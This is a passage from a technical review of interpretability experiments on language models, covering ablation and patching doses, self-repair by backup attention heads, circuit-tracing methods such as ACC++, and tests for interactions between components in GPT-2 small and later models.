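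A value resampled from a balanced set of prompts usually has a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the correct answer to the prompt it came from. The edit therefore leaves the signal roughly intact about half the time and reverses it the other half. In zero, mean and resample ablation, the data rather than the researcher determines the dose.

Replacing a component's value with the same value on both prompts removes whatever distinction between them the component carries. If later components respond linearly, this replacement cannot systematically reverse their response to the distinction. Swapping the component's values between the two prompts can, because each prompt then receives the other's value. Wang and colleagues made such a swap when they patched the S-inhibition heads, and it reversed the model's preference between the names.

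### How later components respond to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study how instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether statements are true or false. Each pair of prompts contained a true statement and a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

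In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner prompt removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed the core and measured how components further downstream responded. These were mostly single neurons, along with individual directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. They had chosen these components from the model's weights because each promoted or suppressed words related to truth or falsity.

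For each downstream component and each dose, the measurement took four steps:

1. Run the prompt with the core at the chosen dose, and record how strongly the model prefers the right verdict.
2. Run the partner prompt with the core at the same dose, calculated from the partner's side, and store the downstream component's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again with the core at that dose, and replace the downstream component's activation with the stored one.
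4. Subtract the new preference for the right verdict from the one in step 1.

The result, E, is the component's contribution at that dose. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Within the range from −1 to +1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here the slope γ measures how the contribution depends on the core. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and it may differ between true and false statements.

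Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They then tested the lines at two new doses, +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variation in the new measurements in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, and about 90% in Qwen and Llama (held-out R² from 0.65 to 0.91).

These results show that the components respond smoothly, but not that the response is exactly linear. The new doses lay between the ones used for the fit, where many smooth curves would make similar predictions. Curves through the three fitted points predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the squared error of straight lines, though allowing for curvature barely changed the slopes. The smooth change is still evidence against a backup component that switches on only after losing most of the signal, because its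 response would stay flat at first and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested doses of −3, −5 and −7, which exaggerate the partner's signal. The response levelled off beyond −1, and only 10 of the 68 components stayed on their line. An ablation far outside the normal range can therefore have much less effect than the line predicts. They did not test boosting, which would need doses above +1. Since the response levelled off on one side, there is little reason to assume that the line continues on the other.

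### Components that work against the signal

Of the 68 components with reliable slopes, 16 had positive slopes, meaning that they supported the verdict more strongly when the core's signal was stronger. The other 52 had negative slopes, meaning that they opposed the verdict more or supported it less when the signal was stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call the first group relays and the second group counterweights. The proportion may be different among components chosen another way.

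One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". Its contribution, summed over the true and false statements, was −2.1 in the clean run, +1.1 when the core had a dose of −1, and +3.9 at −7. These measurements suggest that the neuron already opposed the core's effect in the clean run, and that weakening the core reduced this opposition and eventually reversed it. An experimenter who saw only an ablation might conclude that the neuron had started to compensate for the damage, which matters for the studies of self-repair covered in a later section.

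A component can have a negative slope and still support the right verdict overall. In Mistral, one direction in the output of head (22, 20) had a slope of −0.08 but a clean contribution of about +0.22, because its constant part outweighed the part that depended on the core.

The slopes also seem to reflect the trained connections between components. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But alignment predicted each component's clean contribution about as well, so it is not specific to the slope. It also does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

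Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They changed the outputs of the name movers (9, 6) and (9, 9) together, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged, and measured the response of the ten known circuit heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven heads had reliable slopes and nearly linear responses, and all seven slopes were negative. The negative name mover (10, 7) had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by the backup name mover (11, 2) at −0.13. Even the name mover (10, 0) had a slightly negative slope of −0.05.

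Two of the remaining three heads hardly responded. The response of the third, the negative name mover (11, 10), fell and then rose as the dose changed. This curve became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues changed (10, 7) along with the two name movers, which suggests that much of the core's influence on (11, 10) had passed through (10, 7).

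## What the interventions showed in GPT-2 small and later models

In 2024 experiments, Franco and Crovella removed or doubled the signal on one edge at a time. They made each edit both globally and locally, so their results show how much the choice between the two matters in a real model.

### Single-edge edits and their controls

The edges came from the graph traced from the name movers (9, 6), (9, 9) and (10, 0) on 256 IOI prompts, which had 14 to 20 tokens each and used 106 names in total. Each edge's weight in this graph is the upstream head's total contribution over all the prompts. The measure of each edit's effect was the change in the logit difference.

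The local edits were small, typically affecting fewer than 20 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the vector before and after an edit was generally above 0.999, and the vector's length typically changed by less than 1%. The edits could still be somewhat larger than these figures may suggest. Adding a vector h that is at right angles to the stream and 4.5% as long turns the stream by only 2.6 degrees, for a cosine of 0.999, and changes its length by 0.1%. Still, when such a small edit changes the answer, general disruption of the model is a less likely explanation than it would be after removing a whole component.

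As a control, Franco and Crovella repeated the ablations and boosts with projections onto the same number of the downstream head's singular vectors, chosen at random from those the signal does not use. If any edit to the head's inputs would change the answer, the control should have about as much effect as the real edit.

This control matches the number of directions but not the length of the edit, so a difference in effect may partly reflect a difference in length. The unused directions are also not always neutral, because the rule that selects the signal discards strongly negative terms along with small ones. In the earlier example with terms of 12, 9, 3, 1, −2 and −6, the rule keeps 12 and 9, and a random control might draw the directions with terms −2 and −6. Removing what an upstream head wrote along those directions could raise the attention score.

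### Agreement with the known circuit

Franco and Crovella also compared their graph with the circuit of Wang and colleagues, keeping only the edges that occurred more than 170 times over the 256 prompts. These edges connected 21 heads, 11 of which belonged to the known circuit, for a precision of 0.52. A trace that starts from the name movers could include only 16 of the 26 known heads, so recall was 11 out of 16, or 0.69.

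Those 16 heads include the three name movers where every trace began. The 11 that the method found almost certainly include all three, which would mean it found 8 of the other 13. Precision and recall here count heads, so they do not measure whether the method connected the right heads to each other.

Precision also counts every head outside the earlier circuit as an error, which may be unfair. The full graph includes head (2, 8), which attends to the verb (such as "gave") and writes signals that heads (4, 11) and (8, 6) use. Wang and colleagues did not discuss this head, but ablating its outgoing edges affected the model's performance.

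### Effects on attention and on the answer

With a few exceptions, ablating a traced edge lowered the logit difference and boosting it raised the difference. Edges with more weight generally had larger effects. This was true of both global and local edits to the edges into (10, 0) at "to", for example. Franco and Crovella plotted the results edge by edge and did not calculate an average effect across the graph.

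The local edit changed the answer more than the global edit on some edges and less on others.

For two groups of edges, they also measured the downstream head's attention score for the token pair, so readers can check whether the answer changes along with that score.

| Edges into | Ablation | Attention score | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) at "Mary" | Local | Falls | Falls in proportion to the score |
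| (10, 0) at "Mary" | Global | Falls | Generally falls, but not in proportion |
| (9, 6) at "to" | Local | Falls | Rises in proportion to the fall in the score |
| (9, 6) at "to" | Global | Falls | Generally falls, but not in proportion |

The lower attention scores were expected because the method selects edges by their estimated positive contribution to those scores. The effect on the answer is a more independent test because the tracing rule does not use the answer after starting from the name movers.

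Local and global ablation differ for (10, 0) because a global edit reaches more components. A local edit at "Mary" can affect the answer only by changing what (10, 0) writes, so a larger loss of attention should do more damage. A global edit also changes the vector that many later heads and MLPs read, because the heads that write signals for the name movers at "Mary" are mostly very early in the model. Global ablations of two different edges can therefore lower the attention score of (10, 0) equally but affect the answer differently, depending on what else uses each edge's signal.

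The proportional result for local ablation suggests, but does not prove, that these edges affect the answer through the attention of (10, 0). A local edit at the source token can also distort the value that the head copies, and if larger edits distorted it more, the answer would still get worse roughly in proportion.

### The exception at (9, 6)

Local ablation of signals to head (9, 6) lowered its attention score on "Mary" but raised the logit difference, even though the head is a name mover and attending less to "Mary" should make the answer worse. The edge ablations that lowered the score most also improved the answer most, and local boosting made the answer worse. Franco and Crovella found the same pattern across all their local edits to (9, 6), including an ablation of all its incoming edges at once. Global ablation of the same signals harmed the answer as usual.

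They suggest that head (9, 6) may have a different role from the other name movers, and call for further study. The result is consistent, but this interpretation is tentative. Wang and colleagues had identified (9, 6) as a name mover partly by measuring its effect on the logits with all other heads frozen, and in that test its output favored the correct name. At least two other explanations would fit both findings.

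One possible explanation is that later heads changed their output in response. When (9, 6) writes less in favor of "Mary", a head that normally writes against that name may also write less. If the second reduction is larger than the first, the logit difference rises. This is plausible because Ahmad and colleagues found that the negative name mover (10, 7) wrote more strongly against the right answer when the name movers' signal was stronger. But they changed (9, 6) and (9, 9) together, so their result does not show how much (10, 7) responds to (9, 6) alone.

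The other possibility is that the attention score of "Mary" falls while its attention weight rises. This can happen because editing the input at "to" changes the query, and therefore the scores of all the tokens. Suppose the scaled scores of "Mary", "John" and "store" are 5, 4 and 0, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.73. If an ablation changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0, the weight of "Mary" rises to 0.87. Removing the signals of the S-inhibition heads would be unlikely to have this effect, because those heads normally turn attention away from "John", but removing a signal that attracts the head to names in general might.

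Two further measurements would help decide between these explanations. If the weight on "Mary" falls along with the score, the second explanation is wrong. Repeating the local ablation with all later heads frozen should lower the logit difference if the first explanation is right.

Global ablation has a different effect from local ablation because the other name movers also read the stream at "to", and the S-inhibition head (8, 6) contributes to both (9, 9) and (10, 0). A global edit to a shared signal weakens those heads too, and the damage can outweigh any improvement through (9, 6).

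### Ablating several edges together

Single-edge tests cannot show how edges combine, so Franco and Crovella also ablated sets of them. One set contained all the outgoing edges of (0, 9) and (0, 11), two heads in the first layer. Globally ablating either head's edges had a significant effect, and ablating both heads' edges together had a larger one. Local ablation, which removed the same signals only at the inputs of the downstream heads in the graph, had a smaller effect.

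They interpret this gap as a sign that the model has redundant paths for the task. The graph also leaves out many downstream components that could use a head's output. For example, a global edit to a first-layer head changes the input to the first MLP, and GPT-2 small cannot do the IOI task without that MLP. The traced edges contain no MLPs, so local edits to those edges leave this path intact.

Global edits to several edges from one head can also remove too much. If two downstream heads use some of the same directions, subtracting both signals from the upstream output removes the shared part twice. Projecting the output onto the combined set of directions avoids this. Franco and Crovella think that signals on different edges resemble each other, citing the difference between local and global effects as indirect evidence.

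In the top layers of the graph, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 connect to name movers in layers 9 and 10 by several routes, forming a lattice. Ablating edges on parallel routes often had additive effects, while ablating edges in series, where one leads into the next, often did not.

For example, suppose that two parallel edges contribute 2 and 3 to the logit difference. Removing both lowers it by 5. Now suppose that the edges are in series, so that A writes to B and B writes to C. B normally contributes 3 to the logit difference through C, and 2 of that depends on the signal from A. Ablating the edge from A to B lowers the logit difference by 2. Ablating the edge from B to C lowers it by 3, and so does ablating both edges, because ablating the second already removes everything that B sends to C. This assumes that the researcher recalculates B's output after ablating the first edge.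 Subtracting B's original 3 from the remaining 1 would give −2, a total drop of 5, and the serial edges would wrongly look additive.

Additive effects suggest that each parallel route normally supplies its own share of the signal. If each were a complete backup for the other, as in an OR gate, ablating either one alone would do little, and ablating both would do much more than the sum of the two separate effects.

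### What the later methods kept and changed

Franco and Crovella's 2025 method and ACC++, its 2026 successor, still split attention along the singular vectors of each head. The 2024 experiments had given only a brief argument for this choice. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* examines it in a toy model where the features are directly observable. The model represents 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its attention head learns to attend when one particular feature is present at the destination and another at the source. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors aligned with those two features. In a larger version with 20 pairs of relevant features, all the pairs aligned.

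According to a theorem in the same work, the singular vectors align exactly with the features when the features spread equally in all directions. When the features are correlated, the singular vectors tilt away from them, so an edit along a singular vector could miss part of the intended feature and remove some of another. Researchers cannot observe the true features of GPT-2 or Pythia in this way, so the evidence for those models is indirect. A few terms account for most of a high attention score, as the theory predicts.

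The methods changed mainly in how they identify which signals matter. In 2025, Franco and Crovella replaced the estimated contributions used in 2024 with relative attention, and ACC++ replaced that with the actual attention weight.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ by repeating the 2025 experiments with the same datasets and procedures on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The three tasks were IOI, predicting a later year, and predicting a gendered pronoun. On IOI, editing the ACC++ signals changed performance substantially, while editing random signals had a much weaker effect. The edits barely changed the residual stream, with cosine similarities and length ratios close to 1. ACC++ selects signals only by their influence on attention, so their effect on the answer is evidence independent of the selection criterion.

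ACC++ also produced much smaller graphs for the IOI task.

| Model | Edges with the 2025 method | Edges with ACC++ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 97% |
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 76% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 58% |

Part of the reduction comes from a less demanding goal. Suppose a destination can attend to four tokens, one with a scaled score of 5 and three with scores of 0. The first token's relative attention is 5, and the 2025 method has to collect contributions that add up to 5. ACC++ only has to collect enough to lower the score by about 3.4, which brings the attention weight down from 0.98 to the threshold of 2.5/4, or 0.625. It leaves out the signals that supplied the other 1.6, though they may have been just as real.

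The smaller graphs therefore don't show that the missing edges had no effect. More importantly, the circuits scored about as well as those from the 2025 method, and editing the remaining signals still changed the answer.

### What a single run can establish

Both later methods trace a circuit from one ordinary run of the model. They need no donor prompts, so their results don't depend on how a donor happens to differ from the original prompt. They also make no edits, so they need no replacement values and later components have nothing to compensate for. Tracing also takes much less compute than patching. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, describe another single-run method and estimate that patching every head in turn takes about a hundred times as much compute.

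From the stored values, ACC++ can calculate what a head's attention weight would have been without certain signals in its input. This is a causal claim about one head, with the rest of its input held fixed. Three other kinds of claim need an intervention on the running model:

- That a signal affects the answer. The change in attention may make no difference to the logits, or later components may offset it, as the results for (9, 6) show.
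- That an upstream head matters to the model as a whole. Removing its output at the origin also changes everything in between, which the calculation holds fixed.
- That information passes through an MLP. ACC++ can find that an MLP wrote a signal, but it does not trace which earlier components caused the MLP to write it.

Manvi and Tajreen treated attention as a map of routes, or edges, and selected a small set that points towards the answer. To check this method, they ablated the selected edges in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M on IOI and repeated sequences, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and task. This often hurt performance much more than ablating the same number of random edges. They do not claim to have found complete circuits. If most edges in a model hardly affect the task, random edges are an easy comparison, so the result shows that the selection contains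 important edges but not that every edge in it is important.

### Whether different graphs mean different mechanisms

Because a trace needs only one run, Franco and colleagues could compare circuits across 3,000 IOI prompts, keeping only the prompts each model answered correctly. They concluded that none of the three models uses a single circuit for the task. Gemma's circuits, unlike those of GPT-2 and Pythia, did not divide cleanly by either name order or wording.

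Circuits for prompts in the same group were more similar on average than circuits overall, but often only slightly. In GPT-2, the average distance between circuits for prompts with the same name order was 96% to 98% of the average distance between all circuits. For prompts with the same wording, it was 78% to 92% in Pythia and 94% to 99% in Gemma. Two prompts from the same group can therefore still have quite different circuits.

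Franco and colleagues also traced IOI prompts in four languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language. Differences between the languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with differences in syntax and 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. These correlations are based on only six pairs of languages, and they don't show whether the differences between the traced graphs affect the model's answers.

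A difference between graphs may not reflect a difference in how the model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had Pythia models continue repeated sequences. For example, if A B C D appears and A B C comes later, the right answer is D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used the search algorithm ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

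The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges. But edges found for only one frequency range also helped with the others, and a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one range also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many subgraphs that do the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found different circuits and different behavior in these models.

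The evaluation method can hide this problem. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Testing a claim about particular edges therefore requires removing the other edges of the same components.

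These findings do not refute the ACC++ results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, and the ACC++ groups were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared the signals as well as the edges. To test whether those differences matter, a researcher could replace the signals that head (9, 9) receives in GPT-2 under one name order with the signals it receives under the other, matching the roles of the tokens. If the head still attended to the right name and the model gave the same answer, the two sets of signals would be interchangeable despite their different directions. The signals would differ in function too if the head attended to the wrong name.

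## Compensation and interaction between components

Ablating a component shows how well the rest of the model performs without it. The resulting change in performance often differs from the component's normal contribution, because later components respond to the ablation and because one component's effect can depend on the values of others.

### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers. Ablating all three known name movers hardly hurt performance, so they repeated their path patching search on the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. In the intact model, four of these heads resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects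 of clauses.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this self-repair. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which favors models that can work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

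Their test used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they measured the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They also replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the total change in that logit. They expected the total change to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablating a layer should also harm the later components that use its output. For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller.

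After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and the late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest after ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The total effect of ablating a component does not by itself show whether a later component compensates by adding its own contribution or by no longer cancelling the ablated one. Suppose A contributes 2 to the answer and C is a later component. If C writes −2 when A is present and nothing when A is ablated, the answer is 0 in both runs. If C instead writes nothing when A is present and 2 when A is ablated, the answer is 2 in both runs. Ablating A has no total effect in either case, and only C's output in the clean run shows which case it is.

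### Measuring repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single heads and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

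In several model families, ablating many of the heads in later layers triggered self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the compensation was sometimes negligible and sometimes so large that the ablation improved the prediction. Because the compensation varies this much, no fixed percentage can correct an ablation result for self-repair.

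Some of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Ablating a head usually shortens the final vector, and the last layer normalisation then enlarges what remains. If S is the normalisation factor before the ablation and S' the factor after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the ratio S/S' is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two-fifths of the lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

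They also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that normally oppose the head's output and do so less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most to the ablation of head (30, 8) compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied across prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens.

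Components also commonly oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of successive layers during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This opposition grew when they strengthened the earlier layer's output. In such a model, ablating a layer should also remove some of the opposition to it, so the measured effect will look smaller than the layer's direct contribution. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so the self-repair of the name movers needs another explanation.

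Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation for this compensation. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may also remove the signal that triggers the others. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place, and a later head responds to it. In support, they report that backup name movers move names in the intact model on other kinds of text. The backups also began to move names in the IOI task when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, the backups are ordinary heads that the name movers usually preempt, rather than heads specialized for compensation.

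### Which responses global and local edits allow

Global and local ablations of the same signal can trigger different compensation. Suppose component A writes a = 2, and component B reads a and writes b = 2a. Component D partly compensates for any loss in A by writing 0.5 × (2 − a), and component E partly compensates for any loss in B by writing 0.5 × (4 − b). The answer is the sum of what B, D and E write.

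| Edit | B | D | E | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Global ablation of A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Local ablation at B's input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Local ablation at B's input, with E clamped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The global edit removes A's signal for every component that receives it, so both D and E respond. After the local edit, D still receives A's normal signal and does not respond, while E responds because B's output has changed. Clamping E as well gives the full −4 that B contributes.

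This could also explain the edges on which Franco and Crovella found a larger effect from the local edit. To confirm it, a researcher would have to find a component like D and show that its output changes after the global edit but not after the local one.

The order of the layers also limits which heads can respond to an intervention. The backup head (9, 0) reads the residual stream after layer 8, so it can respond to a global ablation of the S-inhibition head (8, 6). A local edit at the input of (9, 9) cannot affect it, because both heads are in layer 9.

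### Finding backups by removing what they replace

Backup heads are hard to find in the intact model because they may do very little there. Gong and colleagues therefore look for heads whose importance grows when other heads are missing. On their IOI prompts, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

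Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads S that the researcher already knows, here the three name movers. It then tests every other head u:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record how all the logits change.
2. Ablate S and record the logits, which serve as a new reference.
3. Ablate u as well as S and record how the logits change from that reference.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

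If z is the list of logits and the subscript names the ablated heads, with 0 for none, the score is

score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S and u}) − size(z_0 − z_u)

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the clean run and averaged over the prompts. This measure correctly gives size zero to a change that raises every logit equally, since such a change leaves the probabilities the same. The subtraction removes any importance u had to begin with. With 141 candidate heads, the procedure takes 284 evaluations of the prompts and no gradients.

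Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail completely at this. Their proof constructs a case in which a perfect backup, b, looks exactly like an irrelevant head, n. Both have an activation of 1. Let q be 1 when the known heads are present and 0 when they are missing, and let the output be

q + (1 − q) × b

| Ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| b alone | 1 |
| n alone | 1 |
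| Known heads | 1 |
| Known heads and b | 0 |
| Known heads and n | 1 |

While q is 1, the output does not depend on b. Heads b and n then have the same activation, zero derivative and no effect when ablated, so any score based only on these three quantities ranks them equally. Ablating the known heads first distinguishes them, because removing b then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

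Real backups are easier to find. Gong and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each score separated the eight documented backups from the other heads. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking of heads by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model, based on gradients | 0.665 |
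| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The benchmark somewhat favors conditional methods, because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their effects after removing the name movers. A score closer to their procedure, the growth in each head's direct contribution to the right name over the wrong one, did even better, at 0.971. But unlike conditional co-ablation, it requires knowing the two candidate answers.

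Other checks make it less likely that the method just finds heads that react to any damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them disturbed the model. Ablating the 16 best matches instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Holding the normalisation factors at their clean values raised the AUC for the real name movers to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result.

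The score measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a head could also rank high because it does more harm once the name movers are ablated. To test whether the top eight heads repaired the damage, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and clamped those eight at their clean outputs. This removed a further 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The top eight heads do repair the damage, and apparently some of them are not among the documented backups.

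The top eight heads are not a perfect substitute for the documented backups either. Ablating the name movers together with the top eight heads gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of ablating them together with the documented backups. Random heads were not much worse, at 1.24. The evidence from other tasks is also positive but weaker, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 between a head's score and the repair it carried out, across 12 tests on four groups of heads.

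A single score also combines several interactions. For two heads u and s, the interaction is

effect of ablating both − effect of ablating u − effect of ablating s

With three name movers, the change in u's effect is the sum of seven such terms: one for each name mover, one for each pair and one for all three. Conditional co-ablation measures the sum without calculating the individual terms, so it does not identify which name mover a head backs up. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel in the sum.

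### The states that separate patches never reach

Circuit studies usually patch heads one at a time and then describe how they work together. Suppose that patching head B lowers the logit difference by 0.5. A circuit diagram suggests that B would have the same effect if an upstream head A changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching A and B separately generally cannot test this.

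In a simplified example, one number summarises each head's output, a for A and b for B, and B always computes b = 2a. In the clean run, a = 1 and b = 2. Patching A changes both numbers because B recomputes its output, so the pair (a, b) stays on the line b = 2a. Patching B changes only b, so the pair stays on the line a = 1. Separate patches therefore produce only points on these two lines, however many donor prompts a researcher uses.

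Now compare two theories of how the answer depends on the heads:

theory 1: a + b

theory 2: a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

The extra term is zero on both lines, because one of its two factors is always zero there.

| Experiment | a | b | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A and clamp B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
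| Patch A and B together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No number of separate patches can decide between the theories, but one joint patch can.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much separate patches leave undetermined in this idealised setting, where each head depends on the earlier ones along a straight line. They consider all theories that are polynomials of degree 3 or less. With two heads, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. On a single line it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has 4 coefficients. The two lines share the clean state, so the data impose 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 constraints, leaving 3 of the 10 dimensions (30.0%) undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

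These percentages describe a space of possible formulas, so they do not mean that 30% of real mechanisms escape detection. The result also depends on how one head's output reaches the next. If the connection is a layer normalisation, only terms of degree 5 or more can stay hidden, and if it is a softmax, no polynomial term can stay hidden.

In real models the connections are not exactly straight, so separate patches reach states in a thin band around the line. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with two attention layers as the components. In every run, separate patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic formulas, but the evidence on some of them was weak. For each run, they fitted the line from A to B and used it to construct the hidden interaction term. In 171 of the 185 runs, the term's mean square was more than ten times larger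 on the states that joint patching reached than on those that separate patching reached.

The comparison shows how visible such an interaction would be if it existed, but not that the models contain one. The runs share prompts and tasks, and the researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the data, so 171 of 185 is not an estimate for models in general.

### The four-point contrast

Testing whether B's effect stays the same after A changes takes four measurements. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's output is v, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output (not for a vector of zeros). With A clean, patching B has the effect

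Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)

With A changed to u, it has the effect

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the four-point contrast:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

| | B clean | B patched | Effect of patching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| A patched | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

Here T = 0.5 − 2.5 − 1.0 + 3.0 = 0, so patching B changes the logit difference by −2.0 whether or not the other head is patched. If the logit difference with both heads patched were 2.0 instead of 0.5, B's effect with the other head patched would shrink to −0.5, and T would be 1.5.

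Patching A and B separately gives only the top row. Patching A alone gives neither number in the bottom row, because B recomputes its output and the result is neither its clean output nor v. To get the bottom row, the researcher has to patch A while clamping B to its clean output for one number, and patch both heads for the other.

Kadu and colleagues took these measurements on the edges from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers in GPT-2 small, always forcing the name mover's output. After they excluded runs with too little variation in the readout, 31 combinations of a head pair and a prompt remained, each with 256 joint states. The typical size of T (its root mean square over these states) had a median of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest contrast in a run was greater, with a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

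They then preregistered two size limits and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from eight templates. Results for all eight templates fell within both limits. The stricter limit was 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, which in the first experiment would have been about 6.5% of its typical effect.

It is unclear whether this near-additivity is specific to the IOI circuit. As a control, Kadu and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task. All 281 contrasts from the real edges exceeded ten times the numerical noise, but only 111 of the 268 control contrasts did, so the planned comparison was unresolved. The early heads are also much further from the name movers, so even a clear difference might have reflected depth instead of function. Kadu and colleagues describe the overall result as exploratory because the registered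 plan required every criterion to pass.

Here, cubic formulas fitted to the single-patch data predicted the measured contrasts badly, with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 for predicting zero.

### Why additive outputs can hide strong compensation

Conditional co-ablation and the four-point contrast both compare the effect of one component, B, before and after another component changes. They can still give very different results for the same pair of heads, because only the four-point contrast restores B's clean output before measuring its effect.

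Suppose components A and B output a and b, and the answer is a + b. B computes b = 4 − 0.75a, so it outputs more when A outputs less. In the clean run, a = 4 and b = 1.

| A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (4) | Clean (1) | 5 |
| Clean (4) | Removed (0) | 4 |
| Removed (0) | Clamped at its clean value (1) | 1 |
| Removed (0) | Removed (0) | 0 |
| Removed (0) | Recomputes (4) | 4 |

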